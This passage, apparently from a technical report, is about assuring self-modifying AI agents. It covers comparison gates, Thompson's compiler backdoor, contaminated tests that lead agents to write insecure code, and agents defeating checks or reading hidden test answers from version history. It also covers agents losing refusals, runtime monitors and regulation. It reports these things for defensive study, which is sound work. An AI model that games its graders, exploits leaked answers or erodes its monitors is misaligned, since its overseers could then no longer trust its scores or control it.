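| Average of all nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

On grid tasks, a model that read one run ranked a harmful change as safer than a safe one about 24% of the time on average, and a model that compared two runs did so 6% of the time. On tool tasks, the error rates were 32% and 17%, respectively.

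Models differed widely from the averages. On grid tasks, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, did better than guessing only when it had something to compare, while Claude Opus 5 was nearly perfect without a comparison. A strong model that reads the whole run may therefore be enough on simple tasks, where the real mistake is to give the gate only scores. On tool tasks, the comparison still helped the strongest models.

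The effect was largest when changes built on each other. Duan and colleagues took 464 programs through ten rounds of changes, with each accepted change becoming the starting point for the next. With the original gate, 30.39% of the programs fell below their initial level on the hidden score at some point. When a model judged each run by itself, 10.78% did. With DoppelVet, two programs (0.43%) did, and both had recovered by the end. DoppelVet still let through about 90% of the safe changes. These programs are tiny, though, and a computer can list all the alternatives to them.

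The results were weaker for changes written in ordinary language. DoppelVet chose between pairs of notes for a customer-service agent to keep in its memory. The agent then broke a policy in 34 of 176 new conversations, compared with 40 when the original gate chose the notes. In the 24 cases where the choice affected safety, DoppelVet picked the safer note 16 times. Choosing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

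Most of the extra work is running every alternative on every task, plus making two calls to the model that compares them. With 20 alternatives and 50 tasks, that is 1,000 extra runs for each proposed change. People must also be able to reset the system to exactly the same state and rerun it, which is easy for a program in a simulator but impossible for a robot on a busy street.

A comparison can't show that either change is safe. If both formulas cut through the playground, DoppelVet can at best pick the less dangerous one. And if the harm doesn't appear in any of the test runs, the model can't detect it. DoppelVet might therefore be more useful to an assessor before approval than after, as a way to search for changes that the gate can't tell apart. Each one found points to a measurement the gate lacks, which people can then add. In every grid case that contained a harmful alternative, DoppelVet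 ranked it first.

A change that is harmless by itself can also cause harm in combination with another. For example, one change might let the robot drive faster on empty streets, and another might make it treat a street as empty when a sensor fails. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes this problem in agents that store skills for later use, and argues for checking skills before they are used. It proposes that each new skill start in a "cold" tier, where it has no influence on the agent, and pass stricter checks to move up. Duan and colleagues tried a gate of this kind in their ten-round experiment, and 6.68% of the programs got worse at some point. That is much better than the result with the original gate, but each of the new gate's reviewers still read one run at a time.

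### Thompson's compiler

Good measurements help only if the program that makes them is the one people reviewed. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Thompson altered a C compiler in two ways. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a compiler, it added both alterations to the new one. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, and anyone who recompiled it with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler. Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, and they never noticed.

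Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a defence that the programmer Henry Spencer had sketched in 1998. It uses a second compiler, preferably from a different organization. Suppose that S is the source code of a compiler, and that C is the compiled version under suspicion. In the simplest case, where C supposedly compiled itself, the method goes like this:

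1. Compile S with the second compiler to get a program X. If the second compiler is sound, X does what S specifies, although its machine code will look different from C's.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get a program Y.
3. Compare Y with C, bit by bit.

To check a compiler against its source code, a tester compiles the source with a second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the source again. If the original matches its source, both it and the final version were made by compiling the same source with programs that do what the source specifies. Such programs should produce the same output from the same input, so the two versions should be identical. If the original contains something that isn't in the source, they will differ. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the second compiler in a way that produced exactly the same result.

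Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. It failed the comparison, as it should, and the mismatched code immediately showed that the compiler was treating a login program differently from other programs. Wheeler also checked GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with a compiler from Intel, and the two files matched exactly. Getting this match took a long time. The files differed at first because GCC's build procedure was reusing an old component that, according to the documentation, it should have rebuilt. An assessor running this check on a finished product will need a very exact record of how its developers built it.

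A match shows that the compiled program corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A self-modifying system's fixed core can meet this condition, since the gate, the proof checker and the runtime monitor (which separately watches the running system) can all be ordinary programs. A language model that writes code usually can't meet it. Two different models asked to improve the delivery robot will write different programs, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

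### Contaminated tests

A self-modifying agent often uses its test results to improve itself. Whoever supplies the tests can therefore influence the next version without touching the agent's code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether contaminated tests could make an agent later write insecure code on ordinary tasks that gave it no reason to.

The experiments covered the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). SICA rewrites its own instructions, and three language-model reviewers discuss each change. Most of the experiments concerned one flaw, in which a program skips a standard security check when it connects to a website. After several rounds of self-modification, each agent attempted ten ordinary tasks, three times per task. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the tests never wrote code with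 this flaw.

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated version of each agent and let it continue to evolve on other tests, to find out whether the flaw would disappear. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30:

| Agent and model | After contaminated tests | After further rounds on clean tests | After further rounds on general security tests | After further rounds on tests aimed at the flaw |
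|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered by the researchers), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The flaw also carried over to quite different tasks, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates, where connecting to a website was only one step. Contaminated agents wrote insecure code in at least 10 of 15 attempts at these tasks, and Hyperagents did so every time. The code otherwise worked, so it would have passed a test of whether it did its job.

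The attack often failed, however. It didn't work on the Darwin Gödel Machine until Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of the machine's internal instructions, which a real attacker who controlled only the tests couldn't do. Even then, it worked with only one of the three language models they tried. They dropped several other kinds of flaw that looked unpromising in early trials. Two kinds they tried later worked at least partly on all three agents.

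The Darwin Gödel Machine probably resisted because it was instructed to suggest general improvements, although as far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody wrote that instruction with security in mind. They can't be certain the instruction was the reason, because the agents differed in their models as well as their instructions. Still, it is an easy precaution that also discourages an agent from overfitting to its tests.

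Further rounds on clean tests didn't remove the flaw because those tests didn't penalize it. The general security tests included a problem about the flaw, but it was worded so differently that the agents often solved it safely and still wrote insecure code elsewhere. Only tests written by people who knew about the contamination helped much. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction, while SICA kept a milder version of it and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the tool that wrote the insecure code.

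If a developer discovers that earlier tests were contaminated, ten clean rounds after those tests shouldn't reassure them. Going back to a version from before the contaminated tests is safer, but this is possible only if somebody recorded which tests each version had used.

Review by language models did not reliably stop harmful changes. SICA's three reviewers raised objections about complexity and testing but let the bad changes through. In one run, the agent described the new behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer dedicated to security. In the first round it approved the change, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the later solutions were insecure. In the next round it objected, and all the later solutions were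 safe. A security reviewer will probably do better if its veto is part of the fixed core, so that test scores can't outweigh it. Ordinary tools that scan code for known mistakes should also catch a flaw as obvious as this one.

All of these experiments used few runs, and every problem in the contaminated sets served the attack. Nobody knows yet whether a few bad problems in a large, reputable collection would have the same effect. Until somebody finds out, it makes sense to treat test problems like governing code, recording who wrote each one and reviewing any that change.

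### Gaming the gate

A system can also pass a test without improving, even when nobody has attacked it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, in a side experiment, one version of the agent got a perfect score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault. It also reports that such gaming was more common when the agent could read the checking code.

Answers meant to be hidden can still leak to the system being tested. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes found the hidden tests and reference solutions in a project's version history, where the software had left them by mistake. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents had the same leak. The older models in the original experiments may never have exploited it, but the more capable Sonnet 4.5 did. An assessor should therefore repeat the search for leaks whenever developers replace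 the model, even if nothing else about the gate has changed.

Cheating on a single task spoils one result, but *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions of a self-improving agent inherit whatever change made the cheating possible, so the damage can build up. If the robot's formula stops the clock before the parcel reaches the door, every later formula built from it will look fast too.

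But selection for high scores doesn't always produce more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured cheating in a line of agents that a program had selected by their scores, using 38 programming problems of a kind not used for selection. The first agent cheated on 55% of the problems, a later one on 39%, and one later still on 32%. A human-designed agent cheated on 39%. The last drop is only three problems, and the experiment can't show which changes were responsible. Still, the results are a reason to measure gaming in each system instead of assuming that it will get worse.

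Besides keeping the grader and its data out of the agent's reach, developers can keep a second measure of the same goal that isn't used in selection. For example, if a delivery robot's clock and customers' reports start to give different arrival times for parcels, one of the measures is faulty.

### Losing the habit of refusing

Language models usually learn to refuse dangerous requests before they become part of an agent. Several groups have found that agents refuse such requests less often after changing themselves, even when nobody wanted this and the agents never practised anything harmful.

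*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tests changes to four parts of an agent: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it does things). In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems and wrote itself notes on what had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with them. The model's parameters were the same throughout.

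In another experiment, a program searched for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The winning workflow produced three answers to each request and then combined or chose between them. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this workflow seems harmless. The step that chose an answer tended to pick more detailed ones, and the more detailed answer to a harmful request is often the more harmful one.

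*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven different models before and after they collected notes from harmless tasks only. With the notes, all seven carried out more harmful tasks on all three sets of tests. On one set of web-browsing tasks, for example, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. Longer prompts can make models behave worse in general, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The share was then 38%, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than their length.

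The notes described how to get things done but not when to stop, because the agents had never needed to stop. In terms of the training formula, refusing is a task with a weight of zero. No one decided to make the agents less careful, but the scores that guided the changes did not reward caution.

The same thing happens when a system retrains its own model. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-training using two methods. Refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%.

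*SEABench* (2026) compared agents before and after self-modification on a large collection of test cases. In 514 cases, the agent behaved unsafely only after changing itself, and in 242 cases only before. The changes clearly made the agents less safe overall, even though task scores could rise at the same time. Some of the 242 cases are probably chance, but in others the changes may have made the agent safer.

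Simple fixes recover part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the other experiment, an instruction to pay attention to safety when choosing between answers raised refusals from 5.6% to only 13.1%. A short round of safety training after self-training helped a little but didn't return the model to its original level of safety.

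Zhao and colleagues let agents remember their refusals as well as their successes. The agents then carried out fewer harmful tasks but also began to refuse harmless ones. A gate therefore needs both a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests and a maximum refusal rate for harmless ones, just as the scan detector needed two limits.

These tests can be small. With 100 harmful requests, a tester can measure a refusal rate of 75% to within about 9 points, so a fall of 25 points would be obvious. As with other small losses that add up, testers have to compare each new version with the original, because a fall of 25 points over 500 steps averages only 0.05 points per step, which is too small to detect between consecutive versions.

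Other losses are sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and checked its behaviour every ten. It was stable for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating from the customer, and recorded the refund as a success. By round 60 it was offering refunds it shouldn't have, and its safety had collapsed. A test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, because the note that caused the change didn't exist yet.

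## Monitoring the system and falling back while it runs

A separate program that checked each refund against the shop's policy before paying it could have stopped the customer-service agent's first unreasonable refund, without anyone having to predict what the agent would learn.

In runtime assurance, engineers leave the changing part of the system unverified and verify two simpler parts, a monitor that watches the running system and a fallback that takes over when the monitor detects danger. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) argue in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* that if engineers can prove that the monitor and fallback keep the system within safe bounds, they can rely less on testing the complicated part beforehand. The limits that Wilkinson and colleagues proposed for the FAA's adaptive flight controller use the same idea. Checking changes before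 accepting them is still useful, because a system that keeps needing its fallback isn't doing the work it was built for.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed to make it safe to upgrade software in running systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

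Simplex addresses this problem by pairing a complex program that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor decides which is in control. Taking a majority vote among three copies of the software doesn't solve the problem, because two old copies outvote a single upgraded one, and two upgraded copies outvote the old one even if the new software has a bug.

Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts lists. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that we can't verify and a slow one that we have proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always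 correct, even if we replace the fast program with a person or a program written later.

It is harder to check a command to a machine, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is the right one. The monitor checks something easier, which is whether the fallback could still rescue the machine afterwards. Let R, the recoverable region, be the set of states from which the fallback can take over and keep the system safe. The switching rule is then:

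1. At each check, work out every state that the complex controller could bring about before the next check.
2. If all of them are in R, leave the complex controller in charge.
3. Otherwise, switch to the fallback now, while the system is still in R.

A system that starts in R and follows this rule stays safe. The complex controller runs only while the monitor can verify that the next state will be in R. As soon as the monitor can't verify this, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it also holds for controllers the system hasn't written yet.

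It does depend on other things that somebody has to prove. Starting from any state in R, the fallback must keep the system safe. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find such a region using a function that separates it from the unsafe states. For example, the function might be above zero in every unsafe state and zero or below throughout R. If the function's value can never rise above zero while the fallback is in control, the system can't get from R to an unsafe state. The monitor must also measure the state accurately enough, and its predictions must account for everything the complex controller might do. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both must run on time.

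In an early demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced a rod on a cart by moving the cart back and forth. Sha and colleagues invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and the rod stayed up. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes the two sets of limits that the system used. The wider set contained the angles and positions from which the simple controller could keep the rod from falling, and the complex controller had to stay within the narrower set. Crenshaw also points out that Simplex could not have kept the rod up if a sensor had failed, because the design protects only against dangers that the system can detect and its developers anticipated.

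### How early the monitor must act

A car that is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second is safe at that instant, as Crenshaw notes, but it won't be a second later. The gap between the limits has to allow for the time it takes to detect a danger and recover from it:

distance needed = closing speed × (detection time + recovery time)

Suppose the delivery robot is heading for the edge of a canal at 2 metres per second, and detection and recovery together take 1.5 seconds. The robot can cover 3 metres in that time, so the monitor must act while the robot is still at least 3 metres from the edge. If the monitor waits until 2 metres, the robot can reach the water half a second before recovery is complete. This assumes that the robot might keep its full speed until the end, and good brakes would leave some room to spare. If the measured position can be off by 0.25 metres,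 the monitor must act at 3.25 metres.

Suppose the robot rewrites its own code to finish deliveries sooner. The new code might make the robot drive faster, or it might do more planning and take up processor time that the monitor needs.

| Change | Closing speed | Detection plus recovery | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.0 m |
| The robot drives faster | 3 m/s | 1.5 s | 4.5 m |
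| New code delays the monitor | 2 m/s | 2.0 s | 4.0 m |
| Both | 3 m/s | 2.0 s | 6.0 m |

The robot hasn't altered the monitor in any of these cases. The monitor still acts at 3 metres, as certified, but after both changes it needs to act at 6 metres. A change can also affect what the monitor detects. If the robot starts stacking parcels in front of a sensor, they may block its view of the canal.

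The simplest remedy is to put the figures in the fixed core along with the monitor. Fixed code can cap the speed at 2 metres per second, and the monitor can have its own processor. If it shares a processor with other programs, Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety program a higher priority, so that a runaway program can't delay it for long. Another option is to design the monitor for the worst the hardware can do. If the motors could reach 5 metres per second, the monitor would have to act 7.5 metres from the canal, which might make a narrow towpath unusable.

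Wear and damage can also make the figures wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Some newer designs therefore recalculate the recoverable region as they run. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a design that does this for mobile robots that follow a path, and that switches between several fallback controllers to suit the conditions. The design stayed safe when they injected faults, and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples. Recalculating the region lets the main controller stay in charge more often, but it also gives engineers more code to verify.

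### Learning networks on an F-15

In early 2006, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a learning controller with a fallback on a heavily modified F-15. The flights tested whether the controller's neural networks could help a pilot control a damaged plane.

The conventional part of the controller compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal aircraft and corrected the difference. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added further corrections. According to *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007), the networks had 23 adjustable parameters in total, which a fixed rule could update 80 times a second. Other fixed code limited the size of the parameters and imposed "dead zones", which stopped the networks from learning from small errors. The system didn't rewrite any code, so it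 was a much easier case than a self-modifying system.

The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup. The engineers worried most that it might command a control surface to move quickly and stay there, which they called a hardover. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the monitors that ran on the aircraft's ordinary flight computers to guard against this in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. One monitor tracked quantities including altitude, roll rate and acceleration, and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls if any of them left its permitted range.

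This monitor acted too late. When the engineers inserted a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disengaged the networks at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. If the overshoot stayed at 4.5 g, the monitor would have had to disengage the networks at 1.5 g to keep the peak to 6 g. Level flight is 1 g, so any fairly tight turn would have disengaged them.

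The engineers therefore added a monitor for the networks' commands, because these go wrong before the aircraft does. It kept a slow-moving window around each command. Inside the window, a command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. If a command kept going in one direction, it reached the edge of the window, and the monitor held it back and signaled the networks to stop learning. If this lasted for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controls took over. With this monitor, vertical acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g. The pilot had asked that no disengagement change it by more than 2 g from steady flight.

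Larson and colleagues tested the new monitor by inserting a hardover at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the load on any part they checked went above 80% of the design limit, they flew that test only if further analysis cleared it. In a few simulations, the monitor wrongly disengaged the networks almost as soon as they started.

In the flights, software froze one of the tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, and two test pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft. They rated the handling on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10, and gave it 2s and 3s when the surface worked normally. With the surface frozen, one pilot gave a 6 and a 5 at first but two 3s on a later day, so the pilots were adapting too.

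The networks did not consistently improve the ratings. They usually improved the pitch response, and in one case cut the unwanted rolling that came with pitch commands by about 30%. But one pilot rated the sideways handling at 7 in two of three tests, because the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to steady it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this mostly to one parameter in the pitch network. A parameter in the roll network could have compensated, but it didn't adjust because the errors during the rocking were all small enough to fall inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent too much learning. With the other pilot, the networks settled on different parameters and the problem didn't arise.

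Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a later series of flights that simulated damage making the aircraft less stable in pitch. In those flights, the networks did improve the stability margins. The monitors were meant to protect the pilot and the airframe, and even when they do this well, the aircraft can still be unpleasant to fly.

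### Why standard verification still did not fit

The NASA team tested the software against its written requirements but couldn't test everything the networks might learn. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues note in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that certification under DO-178B requires software to behave in service as it did in testing. For a learning system, somebody has to show that learning will settle on a good answer quickly enough and without becoming unstable. Good performance can also cause problems, because once a controller is working well, its commands hardly change, and the learning algorithm may have little to learn from except sensor noise.

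In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) ran 487 simulations of a research model of the F-15 controller from 2001, each with different settings. In slightly over half, the controller ended up producing "not a number", the value a computer gives when a calculation has no valid result. This never happened with the neural networks removed. They also tried a model checker, a tool that explores the states a program can reach, but it ran out of memory on its first pass through the control loop. When they ran it on the roll network alone, it found the fault, which was that the program passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting the value fixed the problem.

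A carelessly written monitor can miss a fault that makes the network's command "not a number" (NaN). In standard computer arithmetic, the test "is this command greater than the limit?" is false for NaN, so a monitor that disengages the network only when the test is true will leave it engaged. It is safer to let a command through only if a test confirms that it is within the limits.

### Recent designs

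The newer work mostly keeps the three parts of Simplex and applies them to harder problems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that this limits what a learning controller may do, and only while the safety assumptions hold, but doesn't make the controller verifiable. There is also no general switching rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) works through two cases with deep learning and notes that engineers have to design the rule for each system.

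A monitor that relies on cameras has the difficulty Crenshaw described, since it can't respond to something the system fails to detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pattern to perception and lets the machine-learning and safety parts work together. This could reduce unnecessary fallbacks, but an assessor should check what passes between the two parts, because a self-modifying system might use this exchange to influence its own monitor.

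A system can also avoid accidents but fail to finish its job. The delivery robot, for example, could pass every collision check and still run out of battery on a level crossing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors for vehicles deal with things like collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget.

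*GURU* (2026) extends the pattern to software agents that do engineering and operations work. Learned agents do the flexible part, a validated program such as a collision-avoidance algorithm provides the verified part, and a rules engine selects between them. This is sensible where a validated program exists for the task, but many tasks people give agents, such as answering letters, have no such program to fall back on.

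### Tasks without a safe state

Runtime assurance works if the monitor can measure the danger, the system has a safe state it can reach in time, and the system can't rewrite the monitor. Protecting the monitor is possible in principle for any task. Sha suggests building the simple controller into a chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. The fallback also shouldn't share code with the part that changes, or one bad edit could break both.

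The other conditions depend on the task:

| Task | Can the monitor measure the danger? | Is there a safe state? | Is there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving near a canal | Yes, from distance and speed | Stopped, well away from the edge | Yes, with a large enough margin |
| Flying the F-15 | Yes, for commands and loads | Flight under conventional controls | Only fractions of a second |
| Reading medical scans | Not at the time, because a missed tumour looks like a healthy scan | Sending every scan to a doctor | Usually |
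| Sending messages | Only partly, because harm depends on meaning | Not after sending | Only before sending |
| Changing records | Partly | The old record, if nobody has used the new one | Until somebody uses it |

The scan detector has a good fallback, but the monitor can't detect when it is needed. Doctors could look for misses by rereading a random sample of the scans that the detector passes. If 2% of those scans belong to sick patients, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one miss. Rereading scans is much slower than measuring the distance to a canal, and some patients will have gone home before anyone notices a problem.

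Stopping an agent doesn't recall the messages it has already sent. The developers can create a safe state by holding every message for a while before sending it. The delay then serves as the margin, as distance did in the earlier calculation. Suppose an agent writes one bad message a minute and the software holds each for ten minutes. If the monitor recognizes the problem within five minutes, it can stop all of them. If it takes an hour, about 50 will already have gone out.

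A system that sends flood warnings can do harm by sending a false warning or by holding back a true one, so neither stopping nor waiting is safe. Runtime assurance can still enforce limits that a program can check, such as who may receive a message, but people need another reason to trust the message's content.

### Why restoring old code is not enough

Restoring the last version that worked is worth doing after a failure, but it changes only what the system does next. Suppose a hospital agent deletes a patient's penicillin allergy from the records, and a doctor then prescribes penicillin. Restoring the agent's old code doesn't put the allergy back. Restoring the record doesn't cancel the prescription, and cancelling the prescription doesn't undo any doses the patient has already taken. The hospital could restore the whole database from a backup made before the deletion, but this would also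 delete every correct entry made since the backup.

To repair the damage, people need to know which actions the faulty version took. The fixed core should therefore keep a log, outside the agent's reach, of each action, the version responsible and any way to reverse it. Some actions have a fairly good remedy, such as refunding a payment, but the others need safeguards that apply before the action is taken.

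The old code may also misread data the newer version saved. Suppose the old version stored the robot's speed in kilometres per hour and the new one switched to metres per second. After a rollback, the old code would read a stored speed of 2 metres per second as 2 kilometres per hour, or about 0.56 metres per second. If it used this figure to decide when to brake for the canal, it would allow about 0.8 metres instead of 3. A tester should run the restored version with the current files before relying on it. The staged upgrades that Sha and colleagues describe would also help, because each new program runs for a while with its output monitored but not used.

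### Permissions for copies and restored versions

A version's permissions need as much care as its code. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units and makes two improved copies of itself. Each copy inherits the limit, so together they can spend 200 units while both obey the rules.

Copies can also divide permissions in a dangerous way. One might be able to read private data and the other to send files outside the company, so together they could leak data that neither could leak alone. When the software replaces a version, both the old and new versions can act at once if it crashes after starting the new one but before stopping the old one.

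Rolling an agent back to an earlier version can also restore its old budget and permissions. Suppose the agent has spent 70 of its 100 units when people roll it back to yesterday's code. If yesterday's permissions come back with the code, it can spend another 100, for a total of 170. The rollback could also restore a permission that people had withdrawn because the agent misused it.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep permissions in a ledger that the agents can't alter. Every version gets a new identity, even if its code is identical to an older version's. When one version replaces another, the ledger stops the old one and activates the new one in a single step. When a version splits into copies, they have to share what is left of its permissions, so an agent with 30 units left could pass 20 to one copy and 10 to another, but not 30 to each. A restored version starts with whatever remained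 before the rollback. If people withdraw a permission from one version, its descendants lose it as well, including any that were offline at the time.

The ledger works like a runtime monitor, because a program called a broker checks each protected action when the agent attempts it. A prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases, including when Zhu and Wang connected it to a modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also prove that the rules hold as long as every protected action goes through a broker. The prototype doesn't check who is making a request, which a real system would have to do. If an agent kept a copy of the company's bank password, it could make payments without going through the broker, and the ledger would still show 30 units left.

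## When a change needs new approval

A ledger can stop an agent from spending money it no longer has permission to spend, but someone still has to decide whether the agent's latest version should be in use at all. Regulators faced this question long before software could rewrite itself, because manufacturers have always changed products after approval. Usually, only large changes need new approval. Deciding which changes are small is hard, and some regulators now let manufacturers settle that in advance.

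### Aircraft

New flight software changes the design that an aircraft's type certificate covers. US regulations divide such changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's reliability, operation or anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer has to show the FAA that the changed aircraft meets the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also divides changes into minor and major, and it lets companies it has approved as design organizations approve minor changes themselves.

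When software changes, developers work out which parts of the earlier verification no longer hold and repeat them. DO-178C also allows for some changes in advance. Designers can set aside part of the software for an airline to alter, within stated limits, without asking the authority for new approval. They first have to show that nothing the airline does there can affect the rest of the software, and that that part can be altered only by the means provided. Developers can also verify a file of parameters separately from the program that reads it, once they have shown that the program handles every permitted file correctly. Both provisions closely resemble a fixed core with a declared range of permitted changes around it. But they assume that people make the changes and can check the result before anyone flies with it.

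The FAA and EASA both treat learning in flight as a separate problem. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which has stopped changing, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval. EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025.

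The roadmap and the guidance don't forbid learning in flight, but they offer no standard way to get it approved. A manufacturer could ask for special conditions, which either agency can write for a novel feature that its ordinary rules don't address. The FAA's study of adaptive software would help with a controller that adjusts its own parameters, but it didn't cover systems that write code.

### Medical devices

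In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they are sold. A manufacturer ordinarily needs to make a new submission for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Almost any useful change to a scan detector that learns could have that effect.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes before they happen. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the agency accepts it, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

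- a description of each planned change, including whether software will make it automatically and whether all copies of the device will get it;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

For example, the scan detector's maker might plan to retrain it every month on scans from new hospitals. The protocol could require each version to stay within fixed limits on misses and false alarms when tested on a sealed set of scans. If a version failed, the maker would record the failure and keep the previous version.

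The FDA decides whether to accept the plan, and the manufacturer then decides whether each new version complies with it, so the protocol matters a great deal. The guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan that said only "the detector may improve itself" would be too vague.

The law also addresses the risk that small losses could build up. Many devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version of the older device that it originally cleared or approved, not a version later changed under the plan.

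Plans of this kind have probably covered few self-modifying devices so far. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 300 studies of medical imaging agents and still described clinical self-evolution as an aspiration.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, including many medical devices and software that sorts job applicants. It doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves most of aviation to separate rules.

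Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. In many fields the provider does the assessment itself. For medical devices that already need an independent inspection, an outside organization called a notified body takes part.

The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if

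the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, **and** it affects compliance with the requirements **or** alters the intended purpose.

An unplanned change is therefore not automatically substantial. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. The description must be detailed and include the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

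This is much like an FDA plan, except that no outsider has to approve the plan beforehand when the provider does its own assessment. Authorities can challenge it later, but by then a system that edits itself every night could have gone through hundreds of versions.

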